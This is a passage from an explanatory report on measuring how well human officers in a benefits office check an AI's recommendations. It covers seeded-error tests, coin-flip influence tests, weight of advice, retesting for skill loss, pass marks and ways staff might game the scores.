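Some decisions have more than one acceptable answer, so seeded errors can't measure the AI's influence on them. Suppose a claimant's earnings change from month to month, and the rules let officers average them over three months or twelve. The office can choose the AI's recommendation by coin flip, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did with their analysts. If officers choose three months 70% of the time when the AI recommends it and 30% of the time when the AI recommends twelve, the AI's influence is 40 percentage points. Officers with a settled view would choose the same option either way, so the influence would be zero.

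This test doesn't need claims with a right answer, so the office can use the ones its senior officers disagreed on, once they have confirmed that both options are defensible. It should again use closed claims, because the coin flip would change what people receive on live ones.

Officers who follow the AI on close questions may still reject its clear mistakes, which this test can't measure.

### Reasons recorded before and after

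Officers could also record their decisions and reasons before and after they see the AI's output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking how many decisions have an early record and how often the officer's first judgement differs from the AI's. A colleague who hasn't seen the AI's output can then judge whether the officer's first reasons support the decision.

When the decision is an amount, the two answers show how far the officer moved:

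weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose an officer first awards £80 a week, the AI recommends £120, and the officer settles on £110. The officer has moved £30 of the £40 towards the AI's figure, so the weight of advice is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its answer. If the officer's first answer matches the AI's, the measure is undefined.

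A high weight is good only when the AI is right, so the office should not rely on the average alone. It should compare the weight that officers give to correct recommendations with the weight they give to seeded errors. If both are 0.7, the officers aren't distinguishing correct recommendations from errors.

Asking officers for an answer before they see the recommendation is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the results may not apply to claims where the recommendation appears first. Busy officers may also type the first thing that comes to mind. The office could limit the burden by asking for early answers on a random tenth of claims.

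### Retesting without the AI

Because skills can fade, the office should repeat the blind test at intervals, ideally beginning before it starts using the AI. Each test should use new claims of similar difficulty. Given the colonoscopy results, the office should keep the AI in normal use between tests.

Small changes are hard to detect. If an officer gets 18 of 20 claims right one year and 16 of 20 the next, their score falls by ten percentage points, but the margin of error on that change is about 22 points. If ten officers decide 30 claims each per year and their combined score falls by the same amount, the margin is about six points. Retests are therefore better at showing that an office is losing skill than at identifying which officers are.

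Officers' scores can also stay the same while the kind of mistakes they make changes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had classified images with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error as the AI when they later worked alone. The office should compare its officers' remaining mistakes with the AI's. If the mistakes increasingly match, the officers are becoming a weaker check on the AI, even though they are right as often as before.

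### Results for the benefits office

Suppose two senior officers decide 330 closed claims and agree on 300. For each of the 300, one officer decides the claim without the AI, and a different officer sees it with a recommendation, mixed in with three months of ordinary work. The recommendation is wrong in 100 cases, half of them approvals and half refusals. All ten officers also decide the 30 disputed claims, with a coin flip setting the AI's recommendation. Officers always have the usual 15 minutes per claim.

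| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right decisions without the AI, all 300 claims | 270 (90%) |
| Right decisions without the AI, on the 100 claims chosen for seeded errors | 88 (88%) |
| Catch rate on those 100 claims | 30 (30%) |
| Wrong approvals caught | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Wrong refusals caught | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| False override rate | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 |
| Influence on disputed claims | 40 percentage points |

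These officers are good at reproduction but bad at catching errors. They got 88 of the 100 claims right without a recommendation, but only 30 with a wrong one. The claims and the time were the same, so the recommendation is the likely cause of the drop, and more training in benefits law probably wouldn't help much.

In an ordinary month, the AI gets 100 of the 2,000 claims wrong. At these rates, officers correct 30 of its errors but also overturn 57 right recommendations, which leaves 127 wrong decisions. By the earlier formula for the value of an approval, 3.7% of the recommendations they approve are wrong, compared with 5% of all the AI's recommendations, so their approvals carry some information. The office would make about 200 mistakes if officers decided every claim alone, but only 100 if it followed the AI every time. The office therefore falls short of what Gaube and colleagues call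 synergy.

One remedy is to send the 87 overrides to a second officer who sees neither answer. If that officer is right 90% of the time, about 27 of the 30 corrections are kept and only about six of the 57 bad overrides are, which leaves 79 wrong decisions. Disputed claims are probably harder than average, but this arrangement still produces fewer errors than following the AI as long as the second officer is right about two-thirds of the time.

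The tests take a lot of staff time. If the senior officers spend half an hour on each claim, the programme takes about 555 hours, or 9% of the time the office spends on claims in a year. Small offices that use the same AI could share the test claims, though each would still need to test its own staff.

### Setting a pass mark

Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and that organisations may justify whatever oversight they have after the fact. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, advises organisations to document a target accuracy rate, an acceptable tolerance and a sample size, but lets them choose the figures. An office should choose its figures before it sees any results.

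It needs one pass mark for whether the review is worth having and another for whether the AI is safe enough to use with that review. A review reduces harm if

catch rate × error rate × harm of a missed error > false override rate × (1 − error rate) × harm of a wrong override

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the benefits office needs a catch rate of at least 57%. A result of 70 out of 100 would be enough, because the bottom of its interval is 60%, but 14 out of 20 wouldn't be, because the true rate could be as low as 48%.

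Now suppose a hospital's AI has the same error rate, and its pharmacists the same false override rate, but a missed error is ten times as harmful as a wrong override. A catch rate of about 6% would make the review worthwhile, but it would be far too low to make the AI safe, because 94% of the errors would still reach patients. Higher stakes therefore make even a weak review worth keeping, but also make it more dangerous to rely on one. If the AI makes ten dangerous errors in every 10,000 prescriptions and the hospital can accept only one, the pharmacists have to catch 90%.

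The right pass mark also depends on what would replace the review. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests seeding errors and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. The ICO suggests manual review if automated decisions fall below an acceptable standard. But in the benefits office, officers working alone would make more mistakes than they do now, so a failed test isn't a good reason to switch the AI off. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly shouldn't be used until it's fixed.

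The office can find a better alternative by looking at approvals and refusals separately. Suppose that its AI recommends 200 refusals a month, that half of its 100 errors are among them, and that the false override rate is 3% for both kinds of recommendation:

| AI's recommendation | Claims | Wrong | Errors caught | Right recommendations overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 200 | 50 | 6 | 4.5 |
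| Approve | 1,800 | 50 | 24 | 52.5 |

When officers review approvals, they stop payments to 24 people who don't qualify but turn away about 52 who do. If the law allows, the office could let the AI's approvals stand and have officers decide the 200 proposed refusals without seeing the recommendation. If they were right about 90% of those, the office would make 70 mistakes a month in total, compared with 127 now. The office would have to include some of the claims the AI approved, because otherwise officers would know that the AI had recommended refusing every claim they saw. Those approvals could stand unless a second officer also disagreed.

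People will look for ways to reach any pass mark. An officer who has to override 5% of recommendations can pick them at random, and a manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate can plant easier errors. Scores can also rise without any bad intent. In 2015, partly because screeners had complained of anxiety, the TSA began giving them up to two practice runs before the graded attempt in practical parts of their annual exam, and pass rates went up. Data can go missing too. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no results from test images in 2013, partly because of problems with new equipment.

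An office can make its scores harder to game by having an outsider plant the errors and by always reporting the catch rate and false override rate together. It should also compare the scores with the outcomes of real claims. If officers catch more planted errors over time but appeals still overturn just as many refusals, the officers have probably become better at spotting planted errors without becoming better at deciding real claims.
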